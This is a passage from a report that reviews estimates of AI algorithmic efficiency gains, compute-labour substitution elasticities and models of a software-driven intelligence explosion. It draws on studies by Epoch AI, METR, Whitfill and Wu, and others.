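where b is the quality of a model's software and k is the capability gained from ten times the compute. They estimate k from families of models with similar software, then calculate b for every other model and measure how fast it rises. This gives an efficiency gain of about sixfold a year, with an interval of 2 to 50.

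The interval is so wide mainly because k is uncertain. The main analysis estimates k from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families. Ho and colleagues find that the best models gain 0.55 points a year on their original scale. If compute grows fivefold a year, a sixfold efficiency gain a year implies that k is about 0.37. Lowering k by a fifth would raise the estimated efficiency gain to 14-fold a year, and raising it by a fifth would lower the estimate to 3.4-fold.

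Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found much faster progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of benchmark scores, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then used the slope of a line through them to measure how fast the compute requirement fell. The median slope was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the scores Scher trusted most was about 60-fold. Individual slopes ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, and some were based on only two models.

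Scher measured how little training compute developers need to repeat what someone has already done. Repeating a result is easier than achieving it first, especially with distillation. One early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of its training compute. Scher's data also include reasoning models, which need less training compute for a given score partly because they use more compute when answering. His estimate is therefore more useful for predicting how soon other developers will catch up than for predicting how capable the best model of 2028 will be.

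In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence. His best guess is a tenfold gain a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He accepts the criticism that the 2024 study assumed all developers have equally good software at any given time. Correcting this could change the study's growth estimate by almost a factor of ten.

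### Gains that appear only at scale

If the 2024 estimate is right, language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions responsible. They started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They replaced its components with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested changes cut it by only a factor of 7.9, including the move to Transformers from an older type of network called the LSTM.

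They then trained both types of network at several sizes. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute, but to reach a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. Extending these curves to about 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives a much larger total:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× |
| More training text for each parameter | 3.7× |
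| Changes that help equally at any scale | 2.6× |
| All together | About 3,360× |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only about 20-fold. If so, much of the measured progress comes from using a few inventions with more and more compute, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing.

This also makes the measured rate depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use a mixture of experts. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises 63% a year, because the advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. But they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so measured against those, there is no progress. A forecaster who extrapolates both the 63% and the growth in compute therefore counts the growth in compute twice.

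The biggest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the conclusion requires extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. The 2024 study looked for changes in how performance scales with compute and concluded they were negligible. But newer models in its historical data also tended to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of new ideas from those of scale. Training both types of network at the same sizes is a better test, even at small sizes.

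Better training data may explain much of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but Ho suspects it accounts for most of the improvement. He points out that models improved during the year before his review even though training compute hardly grew, which is hard to explain with methods that only help at scale. Automated researchers might be able to keep improving data without larger training runs, for example by writing better tasks for reinforcement learning.

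Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case of dependence on scale:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until A equals T, after which capability stays at T². The paper also gives a reason why the real limit may be softer. Researchers expected to have more compute every year, which may be why they found methods that work best at large scale. If they expected compute to stay fixed, they would look for methods that suit smaller runs, as academic researchers already do.

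### How well can labour replace experiments?

Research takes labour, whether human or AI, and experiment compute. Economists often combine two such inputs with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

research effort = [w × Lᵖ + (1 − w) × Eᵖ]^(1/p), with p = (σ − 1)/σ

L is labour and E is experiment compute, both measured relative to today, and w is the weight of labour. The higher σ is, the more easily labour can replace experiments. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Lʷ × E¹⁻ʷ, the form used earlier to divide chips between AI researchers and experiments.

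Suppose a company gets 100 times as much labour but no more experiment compute. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, p is −1, and research effort rises to

1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5) = 1.98

so it only doubles. The next table shows other elasticities, and also a weight of 0.15 for labour, which is the value implied by Dean's split of research compute in late 2027.

| Elasticity | Research effort, equal weights | Research effort, labour weight 0.15 |
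|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 1.2× |
| 0.8 | 5.3× | 1.5× |
| 1 | 10× | 2× |
| 2 | 30× | 5.5× |

The weight on labour matters about as much as the elasticity. If that weight is only 0.15, even an elasticity of 2 gives less than a sixfold increase.

When the elasticity is below 1, adding labour alone can raise research effort only up to a limit. With equal weights on labour and compute, that limit is 2 times the starting level at an elasticity of 0.5, 16 times at 0.8 and 512 times at 0.9. An elasticity just below 1 would therefore allow a large acceleration before compute became a bottleneck.

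### Estimating the elasticity from company data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity, σ, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek balanced compute and labour between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using far more compute per employee. If it spends efficiently, a 1% rise in salaries relative to the price of compute raises its compute per employee by σ%.

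Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, which would make them good substitutes. But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the latest models, and those have grown. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, using the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run as the input, and got −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

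A made-up example shows how the same data can give such different answers. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to salaries, frontier models take 1,000 times as much compute, and a company uses 1,000 times as much research compute per employee. By the first method, a 10-fold price change led to a 1,000-fold change in use, so the elasticity is 3. By the second, a near-frontier experiment has become 100 times more expensive relative to salaries, but the company runs the same number per employee. It has not replaced any experiments with labour, so the elasticity is zero.

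| What the company combines with labour | Main estimate | Only data since 2020 | Different compute prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | 1.49 | 0.89 |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | −0.77 | −0.13 |

Calculating compute prices differently lowers even the optimistic estimate to slightly below 1. The data also include only 27 observations, and the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff.

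Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Their second estimate therefore mostly shows whether headcount responded to prices after accounting for training compute. That is weak evidence about how researchers use experiments, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong.

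Giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute would provide better evidence, but this is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### The case for a software-driven acceleration

In the strongest version of the argument for acceleration, AI researchers improve the software that runs them. The same chips can then run more or better researchers, who improve the software further. Whether this speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If labour alone drives research,

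growth of A ∝ L^λ / A^β

as in the earlier equation for experiments. If better software also makes AI researchers proportionally cheaper to run, L rises in line with A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress therefore accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1. With λ = 1 and r = 2, every doubling of efficiency takes 71% as long as the one before. With r = 0.7, it takes 1.35 times as long.

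Existing estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, two proponents of this argument, point out that these estimates are based on only threefold annual software progress. Using Ho's tenfold figure would roughly double them, since ln 10 / ln 3 is 2.1. But the estimates also attribute to researchers some gains that may have come from larger training runs, so the true value of r could be lower.

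The elasticity determines whether r > 1 is enough for research to speed up without limit. Whitfill and Wu show that it is enough if the elasticity is above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, labour's weight times r must exceed 1, so with equal weights r must be above 2. If the elasticity is below 1, research speeds up without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

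Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, simulates what happens after AI has fully automated AI research. Davidson and Houlden assume 30 AI systems for every human researcher, each as capable as the human and thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. If labour and compute have equal weights and experiment compute stays fixed, this would raise research effort 240-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 2, 30-fold at 1 and twofold at 0.5. They acknowledge that guesswork significantly affects their results.

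Tadepalli's model also includes a software intelligence explosion, but its conditions cover only how AI labour replaces human labour. The model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of experiment or training compute prevents the explosion.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters put more weight on choosing better experiments. Their model treats research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and interpreting the results, separately from the number of experiments. If extra labour only doubled a company's research effort, but its AI researchers also learned three times as much from each experiment, the company would make six times as much progress as before.

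Researchers seem to have room for improvement. METR interviewed two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. They had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. AI's judgement has also improved. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The comparison doesn't show how much better the decisions were or how many experiments they saved.

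Good judgement may not make up for scarce compute if an idea's value shows only at full scale. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." An AI researcher with excellent taste could discard the worst ideas sooner but would still need large runs to choose among the rest. Ho expects compute to be a strong bottleneck for reasons like this, but he still gives about a 15% chance to a software improvement as extreme as 100,000-fold within a year of automating AI research.

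### What agents achieve with more money

METR also used the NanoGPT competition to compare the returns on human and AI labour. People had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that another 1% took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly optimised version. The models found some improvements cheaply, but according to Cunningham and colleagues their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars.

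Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. The agents quickly find the easy improvements, and more searching then adds little. Experiments in this competition need little compute, so the limit was probably the agents' ability. A company that added many more agents of this kind would soon gain little from them, even with plenty of compute for experiments. More capable agents might find harder improvements, though, and these results cover only one task.

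AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, the run would still use half as much as before, so overall efficiency would only double. Some parts also have natural limits. If the low-level code for a chip already runs at half the possible speed, it can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve limit it.

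### The retraining delay

A better training method makes AI researchers more capable only after the company has used it to train a new model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) represents this as a delay between an improvement and the resulting increase in research productivity, which includes the time to train, evaluate and deploy the new model. Even if r is above 1, each round of feedback takes at least this long.

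Companies can respond to faster progress by training for less time. The table shows the best run length under the earlier formula for faster algorithmic gains, with the chip gain kept at 1.35-fold a year.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Best run length | FLOP from the same chips, relative to an 8.6-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 8.6 months | 100% |
| 10× | 4.6 months | 54% |
| 100× | 2.4 months | 29% |
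| 1,000× | 1.7 months | 19% |

At a thousandfold gain a year, a company could train about seven models in succession, each with about a fifth of the usual compute. Retraining would therefore slow an acceleration but not prevent it. The slowdown would be greater if the most valuable new methods worked only at large scale, because short runs would lose some of those methods' benefit.

Some improvements avoid the delay. More efficient code for running a model lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and better tools or instructions can make an existing model more useful. Post-training an existing model also takes less time than pre-training a new one. But NanoGPT agents gained little from extra spending, which suggests that running more of them doesn't yet help much.

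### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could now accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

r × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

with all changes measured on logarithmic scales. They put r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that the ECI rises about 15 points for every tenfold increase in efficiency, or 6.5 points per unit of natural logarithm. The condition is then met if one ECI point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

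The observed figure appears to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold speed-up, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger.

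The conclusion depends on how fast algorithms improve. In the next table, research effort always grows threefold a year, and only the algorithmic gain varies.

| Algorithmic gain per year | r | Research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1× (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3× (the 2024 study) | 1 | 15% |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 1.6 | 9.4% |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 2.1 | 7.3% |

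At rates above about sevenfold a year, the requirement falls below 9% and the conclusion reverses. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower r and raise the requirement. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

The 9% is also uncertain. It is probably too high as an average, because it assumes that a self-reported gain in engineering speed is an equal gain in research effort. But the rate may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If three quarters of the fourfold gain came with the last six points, the recent rate would be about 17% a point, above even the 15% requirement.

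Another calculation in the same paper gives a lower figure. Older estimates imply that raising a model's score by one ECI point helps research about as much as running 15–30% more AI researchers. If running them takes 15% of research spending, as in Dean's split for late 2027, one point adds only 2–5% to research effort. By this method, unless r is well above 1, at least half of research spending would have to go to running AI researchers for the feedback to become self-sustaining.

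Whitfill and Cunningham, both at METR, discuss the paper in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026). They call the calibration "very loose" and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress.

METR later found that benchmark progress at Anthropic has run 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. This is relevant to that link, but it doesn't show that the acceleration could sustain itself. Anthropic's R&D compute was also growing rapidly, so the company's pace shows little about what its AI researchers could do if the supply of chips stopped growing.
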